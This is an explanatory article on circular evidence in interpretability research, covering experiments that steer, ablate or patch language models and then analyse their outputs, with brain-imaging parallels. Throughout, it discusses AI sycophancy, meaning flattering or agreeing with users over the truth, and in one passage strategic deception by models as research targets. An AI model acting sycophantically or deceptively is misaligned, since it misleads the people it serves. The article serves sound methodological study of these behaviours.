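# Circular evidence in interpretability when the data come from a steered or ablated model

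## How edited models come to supply the data

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network, usually a large language model, when it produces an output. A standard method is to change something inside the model while it runs and observe how the text changes. Researchers sometimes also use what the edited model produces as data for a further study of the same model, which can make the evidence circular. If they steer a model along an internal direction and then find that direction in the resulting data, the finding may only reflect the steering.

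The running example is sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users or flattering them instead of telling the truth.

### Activations, layers and directions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, through a stack of layers. For each token, each layer computes a list of several thousand numbers called the activation, usually written h. A question of twenty tokens therefore gives twenty activations at layer 13, another twenty at layer 14, and so on.

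Each layer adds to the model's activation instead of overwriting it. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the activation after a layer as the activation before it plus the outputs of the layer's attention, which moves information between tokens, and its MLP, which transforms that information at each token. So a vector added at layer 13 stays in the activation, and every later layer receives it as input, unless the output of one of those layers cancels it.

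A direction is another list of numbers of the same length, which one can picture as an arrow in the space of possible activations. The projection of h onto a direction v measures how far h extends along v, and is usually calculated as the dot product, v·h. If v stands for sycophancy, the activations on a gushing reply should have a larger projection than those on a blunt one. Whether models store concepts this way is unsettled. Barez and colleagues call the idea a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

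The simplest way to estimate a direction is the difference in means. The researcher gathers contrastive data, two sets of examples meant to differ only in the concept, and subtracts one average from the other:

v = (average h on sycophantic examples) − (average h on non-sycophantic examples)

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, did this for sycophancy and six other behaviours. Their examples were two-choice questions, each followed once by the letter of the sycophantic answer and once by the letter of the other answer. They recorded the activation at that letter. The subtraction picks up any difference between the two sets, including unintended ones, so the sets need to be built carefully. In this format, the activations always split by whether the letter was A or B, but they split by behaviour only from about a third of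 the way through the layers.

Researchers can find a direction by training a probe, a small classifier that tells sycophantic from non-sycophantic examples by their activations alone. If the classifier is linear, its weights form a vector that can serve as v. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) took its sycophancy direction from a probe and then used it to steer two small open models.

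### Three ways to edit a running model

Steering adds the direction back in while the model writes:

h → h + αv

The number α sets how strongly the vector v is applied, and a negative α reverses its direction. Panickssery and colleagues told Llama 2 7B that people should eat only dessert at every meal and asked what it thought. With the sycophancy vector added at layer 13 and α at 2, the model called this a great idea. With α at −2, it declined to recommend the diet and mentioned sugar and fat. Successful steering is evidence that v influences the behaviour but does not explain it, as Barez and colleagues warn, because the added vector may change several features at once or work through an unintended pathway.

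Ablation removes a direction or a component from the model's computation. To ablate a direction, the researcher subtracts the part of h that lies along it, which leaves h − (u·h)u, where u is v rescaled to length one. The projection is then exactly zero. To ablate a component, the researcher replaces its output with zero or an average. One experiment in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) zeroed single attention heads (the units that make up the attention part of a layer) in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Accuracy rose by up to 44% in the runs that had produced sycophantic answers and fell by at most 6% in plain runs.

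Activation patching copies an internal value from one run into another. In the same model, copying the outputs of four heads from the plain run into the sycophantic run cut the sycophancy rate from 100% to 13.5%. The researchers had built the sycophantic run so that every example in it was sycophantic, which means the 100% is not a finding about the model.

### The loop

Put estimation and editing together and the following procedure suggests itself.

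1. Estimate a sycophancy vector v from contrastive data.
2. Run the model on ordinary prompts with αv added.
3. Collect what the model produces and file it under "sycophantic". The clean model, meaning the same model with no edit, supplies the "non-sycophantic" examples.
4. Analyse the two sets, and find v.

Finding v can mean that a new difference in means points almost the same way as v, that a new probe has weights close to v, or that projection onto v separates the two sets nearly perfectly. Any of these results is easy to report as confirmation, because the same direction appeared in thousands of new examples.

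Ablation can produce the same circularity. The researcher removes the direction v from the model, labels the resulting text "non-sycophantic", compares it with the unedited model's output, and finds that the two differ along v.

Each step is legitimate on its own. Researchers routinely estimate a vector and steer with it. Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, also collect steered text under a concept label, but they use it to train safety classifiers rather than look for the vector in it. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, analyse the insides of a steered model to learn how steering works, and a steered model is the right thing to study for that purpose. The problem arises when someone treats the result of step 4 as evidence about the clean model.

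### What the researcher keeps

An edited run leaves behind different sorts of material, and a good deal turns on which of them goes into the analysis.

Stored activations are the most direct way for an edited model to supply the data. Cheng and colleagues, who study refusal (a model's declining to answer harmful requests), run a model on the same text with and without a steering vector and treat the two sets of activations as a contrastive pair. At the edited layer, the two sets differ by exactly the vector times the steering coefficient α. At later layers, the difference also includes the vector's effects on the network's subsequent computation. An analyst who uses these stored activations is therefore working with data that include a vector the experimenters added.

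Text from a steered model contains no activations, so any trace of the steering vector v can survive only in the model's choice of words. To look for v, the analyst has to run the text through a model again. An unsteered model computes its activations from the words alone, but a model that is still steered has αv added a second time, which makes the data effectively equivalent to activations stored during steering. *A Practical Method for Generating String Counterfactuals* (2024) describes an older route from edited internals to text, in which researchers edit a representation, for instance by erasing gender from it or shifting it towards negative sentiment, and then derive a sentence that corresponds to the edited version.

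An edited model's answers about itself can also serve as data. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) made a vector for "all caps" by recording a model's activations on a prompt written in capitals and subtracting those on a control prompt. Lindsey then added the vector to the model's activations, told the model that "thoughts" might have been injected, and asked whether it noticed one. With a well-chosen layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports a false-alarm rate of about zero.

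Such answers are also text, but the researcher treats them as the model's reports on itself and checks them against the known edit. A strongly steered model can pass this check without any access to its internal state, because it can infer the subject from its own last few sentences, which keep returning to it. Lindsey therefore looks for cases where the model detects the vector before the vector could have affected the output, and also cautions that injection puts models in a situation unlike any they meet in training or deployment.

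### Why researchers make data this way

Researchers take data from edited models mostly because natural examples are scarce. Safety training makes bad behaviour rare, which is good for users but makes that behaviour harder to study or detect. Deshpande and colleagues describe this as a paradox, since safer models produce fewer violations from which to train a detector. Steering is attractive because it needs little real data. They estimated each of their vectors from 128 contrastive pairs, and each vector can then be used on any number of prompts.

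Deception is probably the hardest case. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that the field lacks examples that anyone can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to make someone believe a falsehood in order to achieve a goal. Most models, in their default persona, have been hard to coax into deceiving at all. When a researcher gets a model to deceive by framing the request as fiction, nobody can be sure whether it was trying to deceive or just playing its assigned role. This shortage could make it tempting to produce examples by steering a model with a vector labelled "deception".

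Edited models are also attractive because their outputs come already labelled. The researcher knows which runs had α at 2 and which had it at 0, so nobody has to read the outputs and sort them. But the label records what the researcher did to the model, and the model may not have responded. Panickssery and colleagues report that, on multiple-choice sycophancy questions, Llama 2 13B gave the sycophantic answer an average probability of 0.63 with no steering and 0.60 with the sycophancy vector added. Labelling those steered answers "sycophantic" from α alone would have mislabelled the set. Careful studies check whether steering changed the outputs. Deshpande and colleagues have another language model grade how strongly the steered text shows the concept, and Cheng and colleagues keep only the prompts on which steering flipped the model from refusing to complying or the reverse.

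The last motive is matching, which is in theory the most respectable. Replies to different questions differ in many ways besides sycophancy. Two replies to the same question, one steered and one not, start from identical words, and the edit is the only thing the researcher has changed. The method in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) tightens the match further. Language models pick each token partly at random, so two runs can differ by chance; this method generates the edited model's text with the same random draws that produced the original. Even in these closely matched pairs, common edits, including linear steering, often changed the meaning of the text in unintended ways, so matching the inputs does not guarantee that the outputs differ only in the concept.

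### Prompting is a different source of data

Much of the contrastive data in this literature comes from unedited models. Persona-vector studies, which estimate directions for character traits, prompt the model for the trait. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) covers 53 traits, including sycophancy. It instructs the model to show or avoid each trait, then averages the model's activations over the tokens of each response. *Neural Transparency* (2025) uses the same method on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, but keeps responses to trait-inducing prompts only if they are rated above 50 for the trait, and responses to the opposite prompts only if they are rated below 50. In *AXBENCH*, a benchmark for steering methods, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) use a separate model, GPT-4o mini, to write the positive examples. The negative examples come from the model they intend to steer, running without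 steering.

Prompted data also have faults. The worry about role-play that Smith and colleagues raise applies fully to a model instructed to be sycophantic, and the resulting vector may capture "acting like a flatterer" better than it captures flattery. But the vector v cannot have leaked into prompted data, because the researcher changes only the words in the prompt and then computes v from the clean model's activations. With an internal edit, v already exists when the data are produced.

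Many studies use prompted examples in step 1 and steering in step 2. This is harmless as long as they don't use the steered output as evidence for the vector that produced it.

Suppose a researcher steers a model with a direction v, computes a new direction from the output, and finds that the two have a cosine similarity of 0.95 (identical directions score 1, perpendicular ones 0). The clean model may rely on v whenever it flatters somebody. Or v may be a poor guess, a direction that happens to make prose effusive, and the analysis found it again because the researcher had added it. If a similarity of 0.95 was about as likely in either case, the test was circular and the result can't be used to choose between the two explanations.

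## What makes a test circular

How much a similarity of 0.95 is worth depends on how often a wrong v would have produced it too. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes this exact. Let H be a hypothesis, such as "the clean model relies on v when it flatters somebody", and say that a test passes if it gives the result H predicts. Then:

odds of H after a pass = odds of H before × P(pass | H) / P(pass | not H)

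The likelihood ratio is P(pass | H) / P(pass | not H), the probability of a pass if H is true divided by the probability of a pass if H is false. A pass supports H only to the extent that this ratio is above 1.

Suppose a researcher initially gives H a probability of 0.50. H will pass one test 98% of the time if it is true and 95% of the time if it is false, so a pass raises the probability to 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.95), or about 0.51. H will pass a second test 80% of the time if it is true and 10% of the time if it is false, so a pass raises the probability to about 0.89. A pass on the second test is much stronger evidence for H, even though a true hypothesis is more likely to fail that test.

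| Pass rate if H is true | Pass rate if H is false | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Probability of H after a pass | Probability of H after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.50 | (cannot fail) |
| 0.98 | 0.95 | 1.03 | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 8 | 0.89 | 0.18 |

Running the 98/95 test again adds little evidence. It would take 67 independent passes in a row to match one pass on the 80/10 test, and repeated runs of the same procedure are rarely independent, because whatever made the first pass easy makes the others easy too.

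A test is circular when a false hypothesis passes about as often as a true one because of how someone made the data or the score. A ratio near 1 is not enough to make a test circular. A coin toss has a ratio of 1, and a probe trained on a dozen noisy examples may not do much better, but these are just weak tests. Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, gives a similar definition, in which an analysis is circular if its test "almost invariably accepts the model" and the researcher still treats the pass as a reason to believe the model. Rubinov connects this to the philosopher Deborah Mayo's work on severe testing, which holds that passing a test does not support a claim if the test would not have shown the claim to be wrong when it was.

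### Which alternative to test against

The pass rate under "not H" depends on what else might be true, and researchers can easily pick an alternative that nobody believes. If the only rival to H is that steered and clean text do not differ at all, any difference between them looks like strong support for H. Rubinov calls such a rival a strawman model. The proper comparison is with a benchmark model, which includes everything important that researchers already know about the subject.

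In a worked example, Rubinov tests whether a toy brain network has a "controllable core", a group of regions whose activity is easy to induce. The network scores 3.02. Random networks without the original's clusters have a median score of 2.72, a significant difference (p < 0.01). Random networks that keep the clusters have a median of 3.00, which is not significantly different from the original's score (p = 0.36). The core was therefore a by-product of the clusters, which were already known.

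When the data come from a steered model, we already know that the researcher edited it. To support H, the data must therefore favor it over the hypothesis that v is an arbitrary direction that the researcher added.

A researcher can sometimes measure how often a test passes without the thing under study. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) studies models trained to have a known behaviour, and gives an investigator six passages of their text generated with steering and six without. The investigator might have succeeded on the unsteered passages alone, so the study includes a condition with only those six. Another condition has three passages of each kind, to match that amount of text. With one exception, the successes depended on the steering.

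### Double dipping in brain imaging

Neuroscientists argued publicly about circular tests in 2009. A functional MRI scan records a blood-oxygen signal in tens or hundreds of thousands of small cubes of brain, called voxels. Researchers usually pick some of these voxels to analyse in depth. Double dipping means using the same data to pick the voxels and to measure the effect in them.

Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues demonstrated this problem in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*. Volunteers looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers used all the scans, including those later used for testing, to select voxels that responded differently between any two conditions. They then trained a classifier on the odd-numbered runs and tested it on the even-numbered ones. It identified both the kind of object and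 the task with more than 90% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

They then ran the same analysis on random numbers, and the results were just as good. They had split the data too late, after the even-numbered runs had already helped to choose the voxels. When the researchers chose voxels with separate data, accuracy fell to chance for both the random numbers and the task. Accuracy for the kind of object fell to about 75% but remained significant. The object finding was real but inflated, and the task finding was an artefact, although the two had looked equally strong in the circular analysis.

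Kriegeskorte and colleagues checked all 134 functional MRI papers that five prestigious journals published in 2008, and 57 of them contained at least one analysis of this kind. They did not conclude that the main claims of all 57 were wrong, since the distorted result was sometimes a side issue and the distortion may often have been small. But they called the mistake "the error that beautifies results" and noted that the incentives favour it.

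In *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) investigated why researchers were reporting correlations of 0.8 and above between brain activity and personality scores. These correlations looked too high because neither quantity is easy to measure reliably. With reliabilities of about 0.7 for the scans and 0.8 for the questionnaires, even a perfect underlying relationship should show up as a correlation of at most √(0.7 × 0.8), or about 0.74. Vul and colleagues asked the researchers how they had calculated the correlations. In 28 of the 53 articles they received answers about, the researchers had selected voxels because their activity correlated with the personality score, then reported the correlation in those same voxels.

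One paper compared temperatures at a weather station on Adak Island, Alaska, with the prices of 3,315 stocks over ten trading days. It kept only the stocks with the strongest correlations and got an average of −0.87, which shows how little a correlation means when the data are selected this way.

Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, accepted that the correlations were grossly inflated but argued that the main cause was small samples combined with strict significance thresholds. In a small sample, only a very large correlation can clear a strict threshold, so the ones that do are mostly exaggerated. Here too, the published figure is too high because of how researchers selected it.

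Rubinov's paper came fourteen years later and concerns a related fault. The studies it criticises redescribe something already known, rather than mistaking noise for a finding, and test it against a null model that omits the known fact, as in the example of the controllable core. Rubinov evaluated network-neuroscience studies from ten journals over five years and found at least one such analysis in 56% of them. He extrapolates this to more than three thousand studies across the field in a decade, but calls that a rough estimate that could be too high or too low. He did not try to assess how much the fault affected each study's conclusions.

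### What is different when the researcher makes the data

Double dipping carries over directly to interpretability, since a language model has thousands of components to choose from. A neuroscientist who double dips misuses a measurement but doesn't change the brain, so a new scan will expose the mistake. Steering, however, changes the model being measured, and a new batch of steered data will contain the same change, so it won't expose the problem in the way a new scan would.

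The main remedy in the 2009 papers is independent data. Vul and colleagues recommend using half the data to select voxels and the other half to measure the effect. Splitting data from a model steered with v does not make either half independent of v, because the steering shaped both.

The redundant findings Rubinov describes are probably the closer precedent, although the paper is about brains and does not discuss edited language models. Such findings replicate well, but they are known facts presented as discoveries. A researcher who reports finding v in data made with v makes the same mistake.

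### Four sources of circularity

In interpretability, a circular test can arise from selection, generation, scoring or judging. These often occur together, but separating them helps because they need different fixes.

In circular selection, or double dipping, a researcher uses the same data to choose a feature and to test it. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads. Suppose a researcher reduces each head's output to a single score per reply and checks how well it separates 20 sycophantic replies from 20 others. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a random sycophantic reply scores higher than a random other reply, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If no head were related to sycophancy and the scores varied independently, the best of the 1,024 would still reach about 0.80 by luck. Reporting that 0.80 as a discovery would be the same error as in the Alaskan weather station example,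 because the researcher chose the head for its high score on those same replies.

Selection inflates real effects too. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that was equally active in conditions A and B and inactive in condition D. They selected voxels by the difference between A and D, then tested those voxels for a difference between A and B. The test was significant at the 5% level in 20 of 100 simulations, instead of the expected five or so.

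Selection is not always obvious. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings*, an audit by researchers of their own field's work, describes how people alternate for months between looking at the data and testing them, until they lose track of which came first. Something similar happens when a researcher tries steering at every layer, chooses layer 13 because the plots look best there, and then reports the effect at that layer on the same prompts.

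Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, describe a subtler case. Researchers group neurons by their activity before a treatment, then find that the quiet ones became more active and the active ones quieter. Some of the quiet neurons were quiet only by chance in the first measurement and would have been more active in the second even without the treatment. The same error could arise if a researcher sorts prompts by the sycophancy of one sampled reply from the clean model, then finds that steering toward sycophancy works best on the prompts with the bluntest replies.

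When an edited model generates the data, the edit itself creates the signal. *Mechanistic Circuit Identification for Controllable Data Generation* (2026) steers a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to write science questions with different target characteristics. Every steered run uses the same neutral prompt, so any systematic difference between the batches has to come from the steering. This is a sensible way to learn what the steering does. But it would be circular to compare two batches, find the steering direction in the difference, and conclude that the unsteered model uses this direction when it writes such questions, because the steering produced that difference.

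Scoring is circular when the researcher calculates the score from the direction they edited. For example, if a researcher steers with a vector v and measures sycophancy as the projection onto v, the score at the edited layer goes up whatever v represents, even if human readers see no more flattery in the replies. Similarly, if the researcher ablates v, a zero projection onto v shows only that the subtraction worked, not that the model no longer represents sycophancy.

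A test is circular when the same judge labels the data and grades the result. Suppose a language model rates replies for sycophancy but also gives high ratings to replies that are merely warm. The researcher computes the steering vector v from the highly rated replies, steers with v, and has the same model rate the new text. The ratings go up because v makes the text warmer. The judge makes the same error in both rounds, so the final ratings don't expose it. A different judge helps only if it doesn't also confuse warmth with sycophancy, which can't be assumed when both judges are language models trained on similar text.

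Fixing one source of circularity leaves the others in place. If the researcher replaces the projection onto v with ratings from human readers, the scoring no longer uses v, but the text still depends on it. If the researcher chooses a head using steered text and then tests it on fresh steered text, this addresses the circularity from selecting the head but not the circularity from generating the text by steering.

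### Overfitting and replication

Kriegeskorte and colleagues offer overfitting, in which a fitted model captures the noise in its training data, as one way of understanding double dipping. Their explanation applies especially well to probes. A flat boundary can always separate n points in n − 1 dimensions, whatever their labels, unless the points happen to lie in fewer dimensions. For example, it can separate three points in a plane unless they fall on one line. An activation in Llama 2 7B has 4,096 numbers, so a linear probe can perfectly separate several hundred training examples even if the labels are random, and its perfect accuracy on them is no evidence that it has found a real pattern.

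The standard protection is to test the probe on examples it was not trained on, but this can detect overfitting without detecting circularity. Suppose a researcher trains a probe on 5,000 steered and 5,000 clean activations and tests it on another 10,000 made the same way. It scores 99% on both sets. The probe has not overfitted, because it has learned a real difference between steered and clean activations and will keep finding it in new examples made this way. But the researcher would be wrong to conclude from this that the clean model shows the same difference when it flatters people without steering.

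Replication has the same limitation. If a second laboratory repeats the steering and the analysis and also finds v, this shows that the first laboratory made no coding error, but not how often a wrong v would pass. Devezer, Navarro and colleagues (2021) prove in *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* that some false results have a replication rate arbitrarily close to 100%. In one of their examples, researchers estimate how strongly one quantity affects another but ignore the error in measuring the first. When that error is large enough, they will repeatedly find no effect, although the true effect is large.

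The philosopher Ian Hacking thought that theories in mature laboratory sciences persist "because they are true to phenomena produced or even created by apparatus". A steered model is this kind of apparatus, and a theory about the steering vector v can fit the steered model's output very well without fitting the unsteered model's.

### Using data twice can be valid

Devezer and colleagues also object to the whole idea of double dipping. They argue that no law limits a researcher to using data only once to test a hypothesis, though methodologists often state one, and that ordinary statistics would break such a law.

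The main example is the t-test, which checks whether the average of some quantity equals a given value. Its formula uses the number of observations, their average and their standard deviation, all taken from the same data. Estimating the standard deviation from the data changes how the result varies by chance, so it no longer follows the normal distribution. Statisticians worked out the distribution it does follow, and using that distribution gives the test the right error rate.

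Another of their examples is closer to double dipping. A researcher looks at two samples, sees that the first has the higher average, and only then decides to test whether the first population has the higher average. The usual 5% threshold of 1.64 standard errors would give false alarms 10% of the time, because the researcher has already excluded the half of cases where the difference went the other way. Raising the threshold to 1.96 brings the rate back to 5%, so the test is valid even though the researcher used the same data to form the hypothesis and to test it.

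This is a good objection to defining circularity as using data twice, but it doesn't count against the likelihood ratio. Devezer and colleagues ask for a correct calculation of how often the whole procedure, including the first look at the data, would pass if the hypothesis were false. Kriegeskorte and colleagues are closer to this position than the slogan suggests. They object to reusing data when the selection and the result are not independent under the null hypothesis. They allow that a researcher could simulate the effect of selection and correct for it, although they knew of no study that had done so.

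The same kind of correction could partly fix a test that uses data from a steered model. A researcher could work out how closely the recovered direction would match v if v were arbitrary, for example by steering with random directions, and then check whether the actual match is any closer. But a correction can only adjust the threshold. If an arbitrary direction and the true sycophancy direction both come back with a similarity of 1.00, no threshold will separate them. The corrected test's stated error rate would be accurate, but the test could not detect anything. Devezer and colleagues themselves warn that statistical validity does not guarantee scientific validity.

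### Circular for one claim and sound for another

Whether an experiment is circular depends on the hypothesis H it is meant to support, because the likelihood ratio depends on H. Take an experiment in which a researcher steers a model with v, collects its replies, and finds that a classifier can distinguish them from the clean model's replies to the same prompts.

This experiment works as a test of the claim that adding v changes what the model writes. If v had no effect, the two sets of text would differ only by chance, and a significance test at the usual threshold would pass about 5% of the time. If v has a strong effect, the test will nearly always pass, so the likelihood ratio is close to 20. This is strong evidence, but few people would have doubted the claim, because almost any vector changes the text if α is large enough.

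The same result is nearly worthless as a test of "v means sycophancy", because a direction for enthusiasm or bad grammar would also have produced text that a classifier could recognise. The researcher can use steered text to test the intermediate claim, "adding v makes the model more sycophantic", provided that the judge was not involved in making v and the comparison includes other directions of the same strength. Even then, the result applies only to the settings the researcher tried, since a direction that works for one model or task may not generalise to others, as Barez and colleagues point out.

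Circular data can also support a conditional claim. Hupé (2015), in *Statistical inferences under the Null hypothesis*, discusses brain scans of people with synaesthesia, some of whom see colours when they read letters. In several studies, researchers started from the hypothesis that these colours activate V4, a colour area of the brain, so they looked only at voxels in or near V4. This let them use a more lenient threshold, and they then reported activity in V4 as a finding. Hupé objects that they had treated their hypothesis as prior knowledge. They could properly say only that if synaesthetic colours activate V4, these are the voxels where it most likely happens. Similarly, a researcher with steered text can say that if v stands for sycophancy, these are the phrases through which the steered model expresses it. That may be useful to know, as long as the claim remains conditional.

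Activations stored from the edited layer would differ between the steered and clean sets even if v had no effect on the rest of the network, so they do not support even the claim that v changes what the model writes.

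## Why the edited direction is found again

The difference between those two sets of activations follows from arithmetic, as does the result of undoing an ablation. When only the steered text remains, a short calculation shows what the outcome depends on. Several of the papers below include parts of this mathematics for other purposes, and the conclusions about circular evidence go beyond their claims.

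### Stored activations from the same texts

Suppose a researcher runs n texts through a model twice, once clean and once with αv added at layer 13. Layers 1 to 12 come before the edit, so they compute the same numbers both times. If the clean activations at layer 13 are h₁, h₂, …, hₙ, the steered ones are h₁ + αv, h₂ + αv, …, hₙ + αv. The difference in means is

[(h₁ + … + hₙ)/n + αv] − (h₁ + … + hₙ)/n = αv

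The activations cancel, leaving exactly what the researcher added. The calculation doesn't depend on what v represents, so a real sycophancy vector and a list of 4,096 random numbers are both recovered with a cosine similarity of 1, even if n is 1. The test always passes, whether or not v represents sycophancy, so a pass is no evidence that it does.

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, compare ways of estimating a direction in what they call an idealised setting, where every positive activation in the contrastive data equals its negative partner plus one fixed vector. Steering creates the same setting by construction. The difference in means recovers the fixed vector exactly, as above, but other methods may miss it. The first principal component, the direction in which the data vary most, can be nearly perpendicular to it. A trained classifier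 may get the direction roughly right but the length wrong. So if an analyst looks for v in stored activations and fails to find it, the failure is probably due to the method and no more informative about the clean model than a success would have been.

In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) make good use of the identity to compare seven steering methods, some of which rotate or bend activations and so have no single vector. They define each method's direction as the average steered activation minus the average original activation on the same inputs. They note that for a method that adds a fixed vector this "recovers it exactly", and they don't present the recovery as a finding. They ask whether the directions for 20 human values are arranged as in Schwartz's theory, which places compatible values close together on a circle and conflicting ones opposite each other.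 Defining the directions this way does not guarantee that arrangement. On Qwen3.5-9B-Base, the rank correlation with the theory was 0.46 for difference-in-means vectors, but only 0.11 and 0.12, neither significant, for two methods that train a vector to produce the desired answers.

Abootorabi and colleagues suspect that trained vectors of this kind exploit shortcuts. Their formula recovers these same vectors exactly, so exact recovery is little evidence that a vector is meaningful.

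The later layers' response to αv is a property of the model, and a researcher can study it by subtracting αv first, but it is a response to an unusual input. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that, almost surely, no prompt produces the same activation as steering does.

### Stored activations from different texts

More often the two sets contain different texts, such as the steered model's replies and the clean model's replies. The activations then no longer cancel. At the edited layer, a steered model's activation on its own reply is what the clean model would compute on that reply, plus αv. The difference in means is therefore

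αv + (average clean activation on the steered replies − average clean activation on the clean replies)

The researcher added the first term. If the researcher had kept only the text, an analyst would have only the part in brackets.

To see how strongly the first term dominates, suppose that v has no effect on what the model writes, so the part in brackets is only sampling noise. Let v have length one, and let each of the d numbers in an activation vary from text to text with standard deviation σ, independently of the others. With n examples per class:

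1. An average over n activations has variance σ²/n in each coordinate.
2. The difference between two such averages has variance 2σ²/n in each coordinate.
3. Over d coordinates, the squared length of the noise is about 2σ²d/n.
4. In thousands of dimensions, nearly all of that noise is perpendicular to v. By Pythagoras, the measured difference has length √(α² + 2σ²d/n), of which α lies along v.

The expected cosine similarity between the measured difference and v is the ratio of those two lengths:

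cosine ≈ α / √(α² + 2σ²d/n)

*On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) derives the noise term for a slightly different case, in which the concept examples are fixed and only the N comparison examples are random. The total variance of the difference in means is then the sum of the coordinate variances divided by N. When both sets are random, their contributions add. The result holds even if the coordinates are correlated or unequally noisy, because it depends only on the sum of their variances. For a real model, the measured sum of the coordinate variances should replace σ²d.

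For d = 4,096 (the width of Llama 2 7B), α = 3 and σ = 1, the expected cosine is 0.31 with 100 examples per class, 0.72 with 1,000 and 0.96 with 10,000. Even 0.31 is well above the typical magnitude for two unrelated random directions in this many dimensions, which is about 0.016.

The formula contains only the steering strength, the noise, the width of the model and the sample size. A researcher can therefore get the similarity of 0.95 from the earlier example for any unit vector by collecting about 8,400 examples per class. Yet a cosine of 0.72 could be mistaken for the partial agreement expected from a real effect in messy data, and the rise to 0.96 could be mistaken for evidence getting stronger as the sample grows.

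Projection onto v separates the two sets just as reliably. If the clean projections follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the steered ones follow the same distribution moved up by α. Take one random steered example and one random clean one. The gap between their projections has mean α and standard deviation σ√2, so the steered example scores higher with probability

AUROC = Φ(α / (σ√2))

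where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. With α = 3 and σ = 1, the AUROC is about 0.98. Doubling α takes it above 0.9999, again for any v.

### Why a held-out split does not help

The same numerical example shows how much a held-out test can lower a good score. Suppose the researcher estimates a direction from one set of activations, then measures the AUROC along it on that set and on a fresh one. The table gives the expected results, including those for a case where the researcher adds nothing and labels clean activations at random.

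| Added to the positive examples | Examples per class | AUROC on the same examples | AUROC on fresh examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Nothing | 10,000 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| Any unit vector, α = 3 | 1,000 | above 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Any unit vector, α = 3 | 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

In the top two rows, the separation is entirely due to overfitting, so the score falls to chance on fresh examples. In the bottom two rows, testing on fresh examples removes only the small part of the separation that came from noise, because every fresh positive also contains αv.

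Splitting the data by topic or prompt, cross-validating, or adding a second dataset would not change this as long as the positive test examples come from a model steered with the same v.

Scoring on the training examples is fairly common in ordinary steering work, where the data come from a clean model. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) describes a separation score called d′, the gap between the two average projections measured in standard deviations. It uses the same activations that built the vector, so it needs no further model runs, which makes it attractive for narrowing a search over steering settings. But noise can inflate the score, so it needs care as evidence of real separation. In the example above, random labels with 1,000 examples per class would give a d′ of about 2.9, although the true value is zero. A held-out set is the right remedy here because the only problem is noise.

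With steered data, it helps to use a test set that the edit did not make. Deshpande and colleagues train their safety classifiers on steered text but score them on the official test split of each dataset, unmodified. Only 41 of their 136 steering configurations produced a better classifier than text from prompting did, so a good result was not guaranteed. If they had scored the classifiers on more steered text, a classifier could have done well just by recognising the effects of steering.

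### Undoing an ablation

If a researcher switches off a component and a behaviour weakens, copying the component's original output back in will restore the behaviour, because doing so undoes the ablation. The restoration is therefore not a second piece of evidence that the component matters, though it may look like one.

Let c(x) be the component's output on the text x. The rest of the model's computation depends only on x and on this output, so the final result can be written as F(x, c(x)). On the same tokens:

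- the intact run gives F(x, c(x));
- the ablated run gives F(x, 0), or F(x, a) if the researcher substitutes an average a;
- the run with c patched back gives F(x, c(x)).

The last run is identical to the intact one. Researchers usually report patching results as the share of the lost effect that returns:

recovery = (patched − ablated) / (intact − ablated) = 1

Recovery is 100% for every component whose ablation changed the output, whether it is an attention head that produces most of a model's sycophancy or one whose only effect is to change one token's score by 0.001. The calculation requires the researcher to keep the tokens fixed and patch every position that the ablation changed. A recovery below 100% under those conditions would point to a bug.

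Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, reports a guaranteed patching result and properly treats it only as a check that the code worked. The study fine-tuned Mamba-130M, a 24-layer non-transformer language model, on tasks such as tracking the depth of nested brackets, then copied the activation at the answer position from a run on one input into a run on a second input. At the last layer, recovery was exactly 1.000, which Jiang calls trivial because nothing after that layer mixes in information from other positions. One layer earlier, recovery was 97.5% on one task and 98.4% on the other. These figures are informative because the last layer still had to process the second input's activations at every other position, which could have changed the answer.

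Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) state in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that a positive patching result identifies activations that deal with the difference between the two runs. If one prompt names Angela Merkel and the other Joe Biden, patching can find the parts of the model that distinguish the two leaders, but it will miss any part that handles political leaders in general. When the two runs differ only by an ablation of c, a positive result identifies activations that deal with c, which the researcher chose.

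A sweep over the whole model would make this look like a discovery. Patching c restores everything, while patching components before c, or alongside it in the same layer, restores nothing because their outputs are the same in both runs. The resulting map would highlight c whatever c does. The patching experiment on sycophantic heads described earlier was different because its two runs used different prompts. The researchers had to find out which heads carried the effect, and it could have been none of the ones they tried.

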